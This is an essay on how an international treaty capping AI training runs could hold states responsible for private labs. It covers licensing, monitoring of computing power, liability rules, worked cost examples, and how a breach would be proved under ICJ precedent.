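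The limit is a hundredth of the cap in the invented treaty and far below the scale of today's leading models. It would also make it much harder for F to evade the rules by splitting its run into smaller jobs. Each of F's four reported jobs would be 75 times the limit. F would have to divide the run into at least 300 jobs to stay within the limit on paper, and at least 30,000 to stay below the monitoring threshold as well. MIRI also proposes that an international body monitor the machines themselves, starting with clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so that officials need not rely on a company's description of its jobs.

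The promise not to "permit" a run is less clear than the number. A government could argue that it permits only what it knows about, relying on the word "knowingly" in *Corfu Channel*. Another party could reply that a state able to monitor every large cluster permits whatever it fails to stop. If F has forged its records, the outcome depends on which meaning applies, so negotiators would do better to write down the one they intend.

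MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published a related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the notes, they call their numbers best guesses and suggest that such details might not belong in a treaty at all. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, each country settles the details of inspection with the IAEA. The same arrangement for AI would let officials lower a threshold as training methods improve, without every parliament having to ratify an amendment. A government could also breach a threshold it had voted against, unless the treaty gave it a right to object.

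The annotated draft also requires parties to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" that other parties take against the development of superintelligence outside the treaty. A state can comply by not interfering, which is much less demanding than supervising its own industry.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed earlier proposals and suggested a "conditional" treaty instead. Companies could keep training models above a computing threshold, but only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine their models, information security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if the risks became unacceptable. The Existential Risk Observatory included loss of control among those risks when it announced the paper in *New AI safety treaty paper out!*.

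The hard legal question in such a treaty is who decides whether to order a pause. If a national institute decides, its decision is an act of the state, and other parties could challenge a refusal to pause only by showing that the risk was in fact unacceptable. If the network decides jointly, the state must simply carry out the order, and other parties can easily see if it fails. Governments would find joint decisions much harder to accept, because foreign officials could then stop a domestic company's work.

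Under jurisdictional certification, a scheme that researchers proposed in 2023, an international organization would certify states rather than companies, based on whether their laws and regulators meet agreed standards. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialized chips to those countries. A state would lose its certificate for poor supervision, whether or not any company had misbehaved. Nobody would need to attribute a training run to the state or prove that it had breached an obligation. The proposal covers only civilian AI, on the view that military arms control will take longer. A laboratory might then try to avoid the rules by taking a defence contract, but if the contract ordered the training run, the run would probably become the state's own act under Article 8 of the ILC Articles.

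Other proposals also use access to something valuable as leverage. *Chips for Peace*, a framework published by Lawfare, would have the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe systems and work together to protect those rules. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, whose argument PYMNTS summarizes in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to admit AI products to their combined markets only after tests and independent audits. That plan does not need the United States or China to sign. But it only affects companies that want to sell in those markets, so it would do little about a laboratory that trains a dangerous model and keeps it in-house.

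In the most recent model, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) contend that states can constrain the development and release of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. If they are right, the United States and China each have a reason to sign a treaty. Their companies might still have reasons to exceed its limits, since a company can gain from a larger model even when that is against its country's interest. Each government would therefore have to supervise its companies, even if both governments sincerely intended to comply.

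### Seven duties, and what each one demands

Based on what the drafts have in common, a treaty could require a state to license large training runs, register computing power, carry out inspections, submit reports, halt dangerous work, punish violators and secure model weights. Each duty includes some things the state must achieve (an obligation of result) and others it can only try to achieve (an obligation of conduct).

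| Duty | Obligation of result | Obligation of conduct |
|---|---|---|
| License | Have a law that forbids large runs without a licence, and grant none above the cap | Find companies that train without a licence |
| Register computing power | Send the treaty body a register of large data centres by a fixed date | Find centres whose owners have not declared them |
| Inspect | Make the agreed number of visits and admit international inspectors | Detect violations during the visits |
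| Report | Pass on known incidents within a deadline | Learn of incidents that companies conceal |
| Halt | Have the legal power to stop a run, and order a stop when the agreed trigger occurs | Make the company and its machines obey |
| Punish | Make violations an offence and send cases to prosecutors | Investigate thoroughly |
| Secure weights | Set binding security standards for those who hold the weights | Prevent theft and leaks |

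If negotiators required a register of *every* computing cluster above a certain size, a government could not plead ignorance of an unregistered one, just as South Korea could not plead ignorance of its undeclared uranium. Governments may accept this more readily for large data centres than for small clusters, because the large ones draw so much power that a competent state can find them.

**Licensing** matters most under a cap, because issuing a licence is the state's own act. If State B licenses F's run at its full size, B breaches the treaty by issuing the licence, however carefully it supervised F. A treaty that copied Resolution 1540 would lack this rule, and any run with a government licence would be lawful. If F lies in its application and carries out a larger run than the licence authorizes, B's responsibility depends on how hard it tried to check.

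Inspectors have worked on private premises under earlier treaties. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, notes that Soviet inspectors worked at a Hercules company plant in Utah under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. It contrasts that bilateral arrangement with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which fields about 100 international civil servants, and with the IAEA, which carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. The centre expects a multilateral AI treaty to need a mixture of these approaches.

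A state that promises access to a private plant needs a statute or licence condition that compels the owner to allow it. After the *Alabama* award, the state cannot use the lack of such a power as an excuse if the owner refuses.

A **reporting** duty needs two deadlines, one for the company and one for the state. Anthropic has sent members of the US Congress a draft bill that would regulate the largest developers, including itself. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require outside evaluators to report an "imminent enumerated risk" to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. That would help the US government learn of a danger quickly, but a treaty would still have to require it to tell the country at risk. If the company and its government had each had three days to report, Australia would have heard of the Medicare intrusion within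 a week of its discovery.

National law is weakest on the power to halt a training run. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to suspend access to two Anthropic models (Ramzanali and Lenhart 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). The order barred foreign nationals, and because Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. The government lifted the restriction after informal negotiations. The episode is poor evidence that the United States could meet a treaty duty to halt training, since officials relied on a law written for exports and could drop the measure as informally as they had adopted it.

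Anthropic's bill would not fill that gap. The Department of Commerce could block a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, and only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing more than a billion dollars in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. No other federal agency could suspend the model. Under a treaty with a cap, F's run would be unlawful because of its size, and a government with only such a statute might have no power to stop the run but would still be in breach.

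The duty to **punish** cannot sensibly require convictions, since a fair trial may end in acquittal. The UN Convention against Torture offers a better model. In 2012 the ICJ held that Senegal had breached that convention by failing to submit the case of Hissène Habré, Chad's former ruler, to its prosecutors, who could still have decided on the evidence whether to bring charges. An AI treaty with this rule would make it visible when a state had failed to act.

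In their commentary on *Article IX* of the If Anyone Builds It draft, MIRI's leaders suggest that parties might explore treating deliberate work towards superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Individuals would then answer directly under international law, as they do for genocide. Few people might be involved, since the head of an Amazon research laboratory estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the money and machines to build a frontier model. But states have not begun to agree on what counts as superintelligence, which they would have to do before a court could punish anyone for seeking it.

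A duty to try to prevent the theft of model weights is about as much as a state could accept in good faith. A company can't recall weights once they have left its control, and one successful theft by a foreign intelligence service does not prove that the victim's government was careless. A treaty could set a stricter duty on security standards, because an inspector can check whether the law requires them and whether a company follows them. It could also require the state to report a theft immediately, so that other parties know the model is no longer under the company's control.

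### Three states and one training run

So far the example has involved only two states, F's home state A and the host state B. Companies often rent their machines, which can involve a third state. Suppose the data centre in B belongs to Cloud Company G, headquartered in State C.

Each state has a different kind of power. B controls the building and can send inspectors or cut off the electricity. A can license F, examine its accounts and prosecute its directors. C can require G to check its customers, keep logs and close an account. A and C can pass laws for their companies' work abroad, but they cannot enforce those laws on B's territory without B's consent, a principle the Permanent Court set out in the *Lotus* case of 1927. C's regulators therefore need B's permission to inspect G's machines there.

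Cloud companies have become a means of control. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. The United States used its hold on one part of the supply chain to influence who may use machines in other countries. A treaty could require states to use that kind of power, so that C would have to stop G from renting computing power to anyone whose run lacked a licence.

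The three states also have different information. If F had run its four jobs in four countries, each host state would have seen a single job under the cap and had no reason to act. G could have added up the jobs if it had supplied all the machines. But if F had rented from several cloud companies, only F's own records would have shown the total, and only A could have compelled F to produce them.

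The treaty could solve much of this by requiring A to issue an identifying number for every licensed run, and B and C to refuse machines to any large job without one. All of a run's operations would then count towards a single total, wherever they took place. F could still claim that its jobs belonged to four separate models, so officials would need to compare what the jobs produced.

B's privacy or trade secrecy laws might forbid G to give customers' data to a foreign regulator. The treaty would have to prohibit parties from blocking such transfers and require regulators to protect the data they receive.

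Not every state will join. If F moves its headquarters to a country outside the treaty, A no longer has power over it, but B and C can still refuse it machines. If F uses a data centre in a non-party, A and C can act. The treaty therefore works better if each party must prevent any unlawful run that is carried out by a company based there, takes place on its territory, or uses machines its companies operate. Once F, G and the data centre are all outside the treaty, the parties have only trade measures left, such as a ban on exporting chips.

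F might also create a subsidiary in a friendly state and keep control in A. The Seabed Disputes Chamber warned of sponsoring states "of convenience" for this reason. If the treaty defined a company's home state by who controls it as well as by where it is incorporated, A would remain responsible, though one company may then have two home states.

### When more than one state is responsible

Under this rule, A, B and C might all have failed in their duties over the same run. Two main passages in the ILC Articles deal with cases where several states are responsible, and neither was written for private companies.

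Article 16 makes a state responsible for aiding another state's wrongful act if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be wrongful had it committed the act itself. According to the Commission's commentary, the state must give its aid in order to facilitate the wrongful act, and it is responsible only to the extent of its aid.

Article 16 would apply if A's defence ministry had ordered F's run and B's energy ministry had knowingly supplied the machines, because B would then have helped A commit a wrong. But in the ordinary case F acts on its own, so no state has carried out the run, and Article 16 does not cover helping a private company exceed the cap. If B never joined the treaty, the article does not apply even when A has broken the treaty, because the run would not have been unlawful if B had carried it out.

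A powerful state is not responsible for a weaker state's wrong just because it could have prevented it. Article 17 covers a state that directs and controls another in committing a wrong. The Commission's commentary, which the United Nations reprints in *Direction and control exercised over the commission of an internationally wrongful act*, excludes "mere influence or concern" and the unused power to interfere. In the *Brown* case of 1923, a tribunal refused to hold Britain responsible for the South African Republic, over which it had claimed a form of overlordship, because there was no evidence that Britain had ever used a power to interfere there. C is likewise not responsible for B's weak inspections merely because B depends on C for chips and investment.

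Article 47 applies when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act. An injured state can hold each of them responsible, but it cannot recover more than its loss, and a state that pays may seek a contribution from the others. The article would cover F's run if the treaty attributed each run to both the home state and the host state, as a clause modelled on the Outer Space Treaty might, because A and B would then have committed the same wrongful act.

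If the treaty requires each state to make an effort, A and B commit separate wrongs, A by failing to examine F's accounts and B by failing to compare its reports. In the Commission's view, each state is then responsible on the basis of its own conduct and obligations. How much each must pay for the same damage is less settled. In *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ ordered Albania to compensate Britain in full although Albania had not laid the mines. A court could likewise order A or B to pay in full, and the two states would have to argue about their shares afterwards because the treaty would not set them.

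Bringing the claim can be even harder because the ICJ will not decide a case that first requires a ruling on the responsibility of a state that has not consented to take part. This rule dates to *Monetary Gold* (1954). A claim against B for aiding A would therefore fail if A did not consent, but a claim that B neglected its own duty to inspect would not require a ruling on A. This is a good reason to give every state in the chain its own duty rather than rely on complicity.

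### Avoiding gaps and double claims

Separate duties close most of the gaps, but they also create more disputes. After a disaster, an injured state could bring claims against A, B and C in different courts, each of them could blame the others, and F could face three investigations with conflicting orders. The treaty can reduce these conflicts by naming a lead state for each run.

The home state is the natural choice to lead, because it can see the whole company. It would issue the licence, keep the count and answer other parties' questions. If the home state is outside the treaty, the lead would pass to the host state or, if that state is also outside, to the cloud provider's state. The other states would keep narrower duties, such as refusing unlicensed jobs and admitting inspectors, and would be responsible only for failures in those duties.

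Civil aviation offers a precedent for moving the lead role from one state to another. *Look to the Skies* suggests that policymakers look to aviation, whose global rules have adapted from propeller planes to jets that can land themselves. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the state where an aircraft is registered normally supervises its safety. Airlines often lease aircraft from abroad, so a state may be responsible for a plane that never lands there. Article 83 *bis*, in force since 1997, lets the state of registry transfer some of its safety functions by agreement to the state where the operator is based, and relieves it of responsibility for the functions it transfers. Other parties to the article must recognize the transfer once they have proper notice.

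The same rule would suit a company with headquarters in one country and engineers and machines in another. A could transfer supervision of F to B, publish the agreement, and no longer be responsible for that supervision. Most regulators have similar aims in aviation safety, but in AI a government could transfer its duties to a state that it knew would not perform them. The treaty body should therefore be able to reject a transfer to a state without working inspectors.

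The remaining problem is how to divide compensation among states. The treaty could make every state at fault liable to the victim for the whole loss, as the Liability Convention does for joint launches, and let the state that pays recover shares from the others. It could also fix the shares in advance, which would avoid a second dispute but might make a careful host state pay for a careless home state's failures. In the case of F's run, where the records were forged and the four reports looked innocent, a fixed share would make B pay something even though a competent inspector in its position could have found nothing.

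## Fault or strict responsibility: which standard makes states supervise

Strict responsibility would make State B pay for a violation by Firm F that no competent inspector could have found, while a fault rule would excuse B if it had been careful. Strict responsibility seems unfair in such a case, but it might still be useful if it led B to watch F more closely. Economists compare such rules by the incentives each gives a government before anything goes wrong.

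### The state as employer

*An Economic Analysis of State and Individual Responsibility under International Law* (Posner and Sykes, 2006) compares a state to an employer who must pay for harm that employees cause at work. Suppose a delivery driver injures a pedestrian. Making the employer liable as well changes little if the driver can pay in full, the pedestrian can always collect, and driver and employer can freely agree on who bears the cost. In practice, many drivers can't pay, and unless the employer is also liable, neither has enough reason to avoid accidents.

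The benefit also depends on how well the employer can monitor the work. A homeowner who hires a plumber usually can't tell whether he is being careful, so making the homeowner liable for the plumber's mistakes would mainly add legal costs. Posner and Sykes conclude that a state should be responsible for what private people do only if it can monitor them at reasonable cost and the remedies against them are too weak to deter harm.

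They find similar reasoning in the *Zafiro* case (1925), in which sailors from an American supply ship went ashore in the Philippines and looted property. States don't normally answer for what sailors do on leave. But the officers knew the local police had gone, and they could easily have kept the crew on board, so the tribunal held the United States responsible.

Large training runs probably meet both conditions. B can inspect a big data centre, and F may be unable to pay for a disaster or beyond the reach of foreign courts. The case for holding B responsible is weaker if F uses many small machines that inspectors would struggle to find.

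### An invented example

Suppose a violation by F would do 200 million dollars of harm to other countries. The chance of a violation is 20 per cent if B does not supervise F and 8 per cent if it does. Supervision costs B 10 million and prevents expected harm of 24 million (12 per cent of 200 million), so it is well worth its cost. But B pays for the supervision and other countries benefit, so B may not supervise F unless the treaty gives it a reason to. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

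Let *q* be the chance that a violation is discovered, and *r* the chance that a claimant can then prove that B was careless if B did not supervise.

**Strict responsibility.** Without supervision, B expects to pay 20 per cent of 200, multiplied by *q*, or 40*q*. With supervision, it spends 10 and still expects to pay 16*q* for the violations that happen anyway. B therefore supervises if the 24*q* it saves is more than 10, which requires *q* to exceed about 0.42.

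Under a fault standard, B expects to pay 40*qr* if it does not supervise, because the claimant must prove carelessness as well as the violation. If it supervises, it spends 10 and owes nothing more. B therefore supervises if 40*qr* is more than 10, that is, if *qr* exceeds 0.25.

Supervision saves B more under the fault rule than under strict responsibility, because it removes B's liability entirely. But the fault rule has no effect when the claimant can't prove carelessness. The two rules need the same detection rate when *r* is 0.6. The fault rule needs a lower rate than strict responsibility when *r* is above 0.6 and a higher rate when it is below.

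| Chance of proving carelessness (*r*) | Detection needed under fault | Detection needed under strict responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | B never supervises | 0.42 |

The break-even value of 0.6 is the share of violations that supervision prevents, 12 out of 20. If supervision cut the chance of a violation to 2 per cent, strict responsibility would need a detection rate of only 0.28, and fault would do better only if *r* were above 0.9. If supervision cut the chance only to 14 per cent, strict responsibility would need a detection rate of 0.83, while the requirement under fault would not change. Strict responsibility therefore works best where supervision is very effective.

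Negotiators can influence *r* through the wording of the treaty. A duty to take "appropriate measures" would keep *r* low, but duties that an outsider can check, such as licensing each run, could bring it close to 1. A fault rule with precise duties may therefore lead B to supervise even when the detection rate is too low for strict responsibility to have that effect.

### If the sanction is not equal to the harm

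The example's most important assumption is that the sanction equals the harm and that B pays it. If B expected to pay only 100 for harm of 200, both rules would need twice as much detection. At a sanction of 80, strict responsibility would fail even if every violation were detected, because supervision would save B at most 9.6. Fault could still work, but only if *qr* exceeded 0.625.

Posner and Sykes found only a loose connection between harm and sanctions in international law. Under World Trade Organization rules, for instance, a state that corrects a breach within a reasonable time normally pays nothing for the harm it has already done. Other states can retaliate, but the losses they impose need not match the harm.

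Compensation for a failure to act can also fall far short of the harm. In the *Janes* case (1925), a former employee murdered an American mine superintendent in Mexico, and the authorities made little effort to catch the killer. The tribunal compensated the family for the indignity and grief that this failure caused, but not for the death. Posner and Sykes would make the state pay for the underlying loss if a properly run justice system would probably have produced a conviction or an award of damages.

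The treatment of causation can reverse the comparison between the two rules. If a careless B had to pay only for the violations that supervision would have prevented, its expected payment under fault would fall from 40*qr* to 24*qr*, and fault would never need less detection than strict responsibility. But if B had to pay in full whenever supervision would probably have prevented the violation, the original result would stand, because supervision prevents 60 per cent of violations.

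A higher sanction can make up for poor detection. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, explain the standard formula, which sets the sanction at the harm divided by the chance of catching the violator. A violator who does 1,000 dollars of harm and has a 25 per cent chance of being caught should pay 4,000 dollars. If *q* were 0.25 in B's case, the strict sanction would be 800, and B would again have good reason to supervise.

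Posner and Sykes see little need for such increases between states, because they think most breaches of international law are easy to detect. That may be true of an invasion or a tariff, but a breach is harder to detect when a company reports one training run as four smaller jobs.

Setting the sanction too high is riskier under strict responsibility, because B might spend far too much on inspections or turn away harmless companies. Under a fault rule, as Polinsky and Shavell point out, B can avoid even a huge sanction by meeting the required standard, provided that courts can tell careful states from careless ones. If courts blamed both equally often, supervision would save B only 24*qr*, and strict responsibility would do at least as well for any value of *r*.

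Governments also may not respond to such costs in the way the example assumes. Voters rarely choose a government for its record on international claims. Posner and Sykes expect payments to matter somewhat, because they leave ministers with less to spend at home. But they knew of no empirical evidence that government agencies try to minimize liability as companies do, and they called the idea an "optimistic conjecture". They expect responsibility to have little effect on an unaccountable authoritarian leader who is determined to break the law.

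### States that cannot control their firms

Suppose B has few inspectors, and supervision can cut the chance of a violation only from 20 to 18 per cent. Under strict responsibility, supervision would save B at most 4, so B would not spend 10 on it. Strict responsibility would make B pay for violations without making F any safer. A very poor state might be unable to pay, and Posner and Sykes expect responsibility to have little effect on such a state.

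A fault rule that takes a state's means into account would excuse B, which would give F a reason to move to B. The Seabed Disputes Chamber feared that mining companies would make such moves. Strict responsibility could discourage this if B had the power to refuse companies it couldn't supervise. For example, if hosting F were worth 15 to B and the detection rate were 0.5, B would expect to pay 20 for violations and would do better to turn F away.

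Polinsky and Shavell count this effect on the amount of risky activity as an advantage of strict liability. Posner and Sykes doubt that it carries over to governments, because governments respond more to interest groups and politics than to prices. A host government that receives F's taxes and must pay for F's violations is more like a business than most governments are, but its ministers might still want F for prestige.

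### Management or enforcement

Scholars of treaty compliance disagree about how much sanctions matter. The managerial school treats most breaches as problems for the parties to solve together. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states tend to keep their treaties, and argue that many breaches do not result from a deliberate calculation of interests. They consider sanctions costly, hard to organize and of doubtful effect. They admit that nobody can prove their assumption, because there is no sensible way to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

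Their view suits a pledge about private firms particularly well, because a company can exceed the cap without any official having decided to break the treaty. If F has fooled B's inspectors, B may need training and equipment more than a fine. Chayes and Chayes also think that a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance overall. A fault rule can allow for this, since it does not hold B responsible for a violation that occurs despite supervision, which has an 8 per cent chance of happening. But the acceptable level depends on the danger, and other states might not accept even one violation if it could produce a model capable of killing thousands of people.

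The enforcement school doubts that states would comply with more demanding treaties without sanctions. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue that compliance is high largely because most treaties require only modest changes. In their model of trade between two countries, a short period of retaliation can sustain a 5 per cent cut in tariffs, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut much above 37 per cent.

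A cap on AI training would demand a lot from the countries with leading laboratories. The example so far has assumed that B gains nothing from F's violation. Suppose instead that an unlawful model would be worth 150 to B in taxes and strategic advantage. By supervising, B would give up 12 per cent of this, or 18, and spend 10. The total of 28 is more than the 24 it could save under strict responsibility, so B would not supervise even if every violation were detected.

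Some economists might not see this as a problem. In *Efficient Breach of International Law*, Posner and Sykes argue that some violations are economically desirable, and here the harm of 200 is only 50 more than B's gain. Reducing the chance of that net loss by 12 percentage points is worth 6, less than the cost of supervision. But governments that agree to a cap because they fear an irreversible disaster presumably do not want to let each other buy exemptions. For them, a more useful test, from Downs and colleagues, is whether the sanction costs the violating state more than it gains from the violation. In this example, the sanction would have to exceed about 233 even with perfect detection.

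A government that wants a private firm to break the treaty can also make little effort to stop the firm and then blame its inspectors' lack of resources. Under a fault rule, other states would have to show that the government could have done better, whereas under strict responsibility its motives would not matter.

Both schools agree that transparency helps by raising the detection rate, but Downs and colleagues use the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s to show where it falls short. American, Japanese and Italian warships exceeded the treaty's limits. According to a historian they cite, the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew about. The managerial approach therefore seems better suited to states that want to control their firms but lack the means, and enforcement to states that have the means but stand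 to gain much from ignoring their firms' violations.

### Who joins and who bears the loss

Strict responsibility also makes the treaty more expensive to join. At a detection rate of 0.5, B would expect to pay 18 if it supervises F, including 8 for violations it failed to prevent. Under fault it would pay 10, and outside the treaty it would pay nothing. A strict rule may therefore improve supervision among the parties but leave more countries outside the treaty, and F could move to one of them. Nauru's fear of unlimited liability for seabed mining suggests that small states would take this cost seriously.

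The fault rule costs less partly because it leaves losses with the victims. If B supervises F properly, other countries still face an expected loss of 16, and B pays none of it. F might cover the loss, but if F is bankrupt, the victims go uncompensated, as in the seabed compensation gap. A strict rule like the one in the Liability Convention would make B pay whenever the violation was discovered and the victims could trace the harm to it.

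A treaty could reduce this problem without strict state responsibility by requiring companies to buy insurance or deposit money before a large run. This would also fit Posner and Sykes's view that states need to be held responsible less often when victims have good remedies against whoever harmed them. But insurers are unlikely to cover a catastrophe in full, so the treaty would need a shared fund or a state guarantee for the largest losses.

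### States that would rather not know

The example also assumes that supervision doesn't change the chance that a violation is discovered, but inspectors write reports that may leak or reach the treaty body. Posner and Sykes mention in a footnote that monitoring leaves a paper trail that opponents can use in court, which may discourage monitoring even by employers who do it well.

Under strict responsibility, this effect could be enough to stop B from supervising. Suppose violations are discovered half the time if B does not supervise, but 90 per cent of the time if it does. Without supervision, B expects to pay 20. With supervision, it spends 10 and expects to pay 14.4 for the remaining violations, or 24.4 in total, so not supervising is cheaper.

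A fault rule can have the same effect, because the best evidence of carelessness may be a warning that officials wrote down and ignored. If B keeps no records, *r* might be as low as 0.2, and B would never have enough reason to supervise. The treaty can counter this by making it a breach in itself to fail to inspect or keep records. B's ignorance would then be evidence against it.

Another remedy is leniency for states that report violations promptly. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, identify two advantages of rewarding self-reporting. The authorities save the cost of finding violators who come forward, and those violators face a certain sanction instead of an uncertain one.

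B faces a full sanction of 200, and half of its violations come to light. If B stays silent, it expects to pay 100, so it has no reason to report and pay 200. If the treaty cut the sanction for prompt reports to just under 100, B would do better to report. It would have as much reason to prevent violations as before, because each one would still cost it about 100. The reduction would also make up for the paper trail. B would spend 10 on supervision and expect to pay about 8 for the violations it found and reported. The total of about 18 is less than the 20 it would expect to pay without supervising.

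The right reduction is harder to set in practice, because after the violation a government learns more about its chances of being caught. In *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting*, Feess and Walzl model violators who can wait to see how likely they are to be caught before deciding whether to confess. They find that, in the simplest case, the best reduction is smaller when those chances vary more. If F's forgeries were excellent, B might keep quiet and report only when a journalist started asking questions. A short deadline that runs from the day any official learns of the violation would give B less time to wait.

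Reducing the whole sanction would also reduce what the victims receive, because the example treats the sanction as their compensation. If B reported F's violation and paid 100, the victims would have to seek the other 100 from F or a common fund. The treaty could instead reduce only B's other penalties, such as a suspension of chip imports, but those would have to be severe enough for B to want to avoid them.

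## Proving a breach and what follows from it

Under a fault rule, State B has to pay only if another state can prove that B was careless. Suppose Firm F trains its model in B with three times the permitted computation, and criminals then use the model to attack hospital computers in State D, causing $200 million in damage. D is also a party to the treaty, which requires each party to license large training runs and to take all measures in its power to prevent runs above the cap. D thinks B did neither properly and tries to prove it, but nearly all the evidence is in B.

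### What D has to prove

In international courts, the side that alleges a fact normally has to prove it. To win everything it wants, D would have to show that:

1. F's run took place in B and exceeded the cap;
2. B lacked a law that the treaty required, or made too little effort to enforce one;
3. D suffered damage;
4. B's failure caused the damage.

If B never passed a licensing law, D can prove the breach with a copy of B's statutes. D has to prove damage, and what caused it, only if it seeks compensation.

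The International Court of Justice (ICJ) has no fixed standard of proof. In its ruling on what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo, it explained that the standard may depend on how grave the accusation is (International Court of Justice, 2022). In *Corfu Channel*, Britain claimed that Albania had conspired with Yugoslavia to lay the mines that damaged two British destroyers, and that Albania at least knew of them. A naval officer testified that he had seen mines loaded onto two Yugoslav minesweepers a few days earlier. The court found this insufficient to prove the conspiracy, because "a charge of such exceptional gravity" required more certainty, but it did find that Albania knew of the mines (International Court of Justice, 1949).

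D should therefore think carefully before accusing B of secretly ordering F's run. Such an order would make the run B's own act, but D would need much stronger evidence to prove it than to prove that B failed to check F's reports.

### Evidence inside another state

The Court held in *Corfu Channel* that a state's control of its territory does not shift the burden of proof to it. But because of that control, the victim may ask the state for an explanation, and the state cannot simply reply that it knows nothing. It may have to describe how it used its own means of inquiry. The victim is also allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence" because it cannot investigate on foreign soil, though the inferences must leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

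Britain's evidence met this test in two ways. First, Albania watched the channel closely. It had demanded that foreign ships ask permission to pass, and its coastal batteries had fired towards two British cruisers in May 1946. Second, when Britain later found the minefield, Albania protested to the United Nations about the British ships but not about the mines, although mines laid without its consent would have seriously violated its sovereignty. Albania also opened no inquiry, whereas Greece appointed a commission at once.

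The Court also considered whether anyone could have laid the mines unnoticed. Its experts estimated that the work took two to two and a half hours. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and Albania had look-out posts on the heights above. The experts sent a blacked-out boat past one of the posts on a moonless night to test what a sentry would notice. They concluded that a normal watch would have detected the minelayers.

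F's run would be much harder to hide than a minelaying operation. If F used 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each averaging 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the run would take about 87 days and draw well over 100 megawatts. B could hardly claim that it didn't know a very large computing job was under way. But electricity records would not show whether the chips were training one model or four, so D would need other evidence that B should have realized F's reports were misleading.

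| What D finds | What it helps to prove | What B might answer |
|---|---|---|
| B has no licensing law | B breached its duty to legislate, whatever it knew | Another statute does the same job |
| A whistleblower or another state warned B, and B did nothing | B knew of the risk | The warning was too vague to act on |
| Nobody opened or compared F's four reports | B should have known | A competent reader would have noticed nothing |
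| The data centre used a great deal of power for months | B knew that large-scale computing was going on | Four lawful jobs would have used as much |
| B held no inquiry once the run became public | B may have known already | The police are still investigating |

D might struggle to prove that something did not happen, such as an inspection, but the ICJ has made this easier. In *Diallo* (2010), which concerned a Guinean businessman whom the Congo had expelled, the Court held that a claimant cannot normally be expected to prove that officials failed to follow a procedure, because officials who did follow it can usually produce the records. By the same reasoning, B would have to produce its inspection reports.

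But the Court will not assume that missing documents would have helped the other side. In *Bosnian Genocide*, Serbia submitted minutes of its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out. Bosnia asked the Court to order Serbia to produce the full text, but the Court declined, partly because it already had extensive evidence from the Yugoslav tribunal. It drew no explicit conclusion from the blacked-out passages. A state that withholds documents may therefore face no consequences.

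D also can't lawfully break into B's computers to get the evidence. Britain swept the Corfu Channel for mines without Albania's consent in November 1946 and argued that it had to secure them as evidence before they disappeared. The Court held that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, though it still relied on what the British had found.

Negotiators could settle much of this in advance. The treaty could require each party to keep licensing records and logs of large computing jobs for, say, ten years, and allow a court to presume that any records a party does not produce would have counted against it. It could also give international inspectors access to the data centre, so that D would not have to rely on B for the facts.

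### Excuses

B may admit the facts but argue that its constitution prevented it from complying. For example, a national court could have struck down the licensing statute as a restriction on free speech, or the constitution could leave industrial regulation to the provinces. Neither would excuse B under Article 3 of the ILC Articles. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) also bars a party from invoking its internal law "as justification for its failure to perform a treaty". The International Law Commission points out that a state's act can be wrongful even if national law required it.

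The Vienna Convention has one exception, in Article 46, under which B could contest its own consent to the treaty if its government had manifestly violated a fundamental rule about who may conclude treaties. The exception doesn't help a government that joined properly and later found that it lacked power over companies.

The United States tested this rule after *Avena* (2004), in which the ICJ held that American authorities had failed to tell 51 Mexican prisoners of their right to contact their consulate, and that American courts had to review the convictions. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that neither the judgment nor the president's instruction bound Texas, which then executed one of the prisoners, José Medellín. The federal government accepted that its international obligation remained. An AI treaty could easily run into the same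 problem if American states or courts blocked the legislation needed to carry it out. The safest solution is to pass that legislation before joining.

**Force majeure** covers an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes performance materially impossible. It doesn't apply if the state helped cause the situation or accepted the risk of it. In the *Rainbow Warrior* case (1990), an arbitral tribunal held that force majeure requires absolute impossibility, not just difficulty. French agents had sunk a Greenpeace ship in New Zealand, and France had agreed to keep two of them on a Pacific island for three years but brought them home early.

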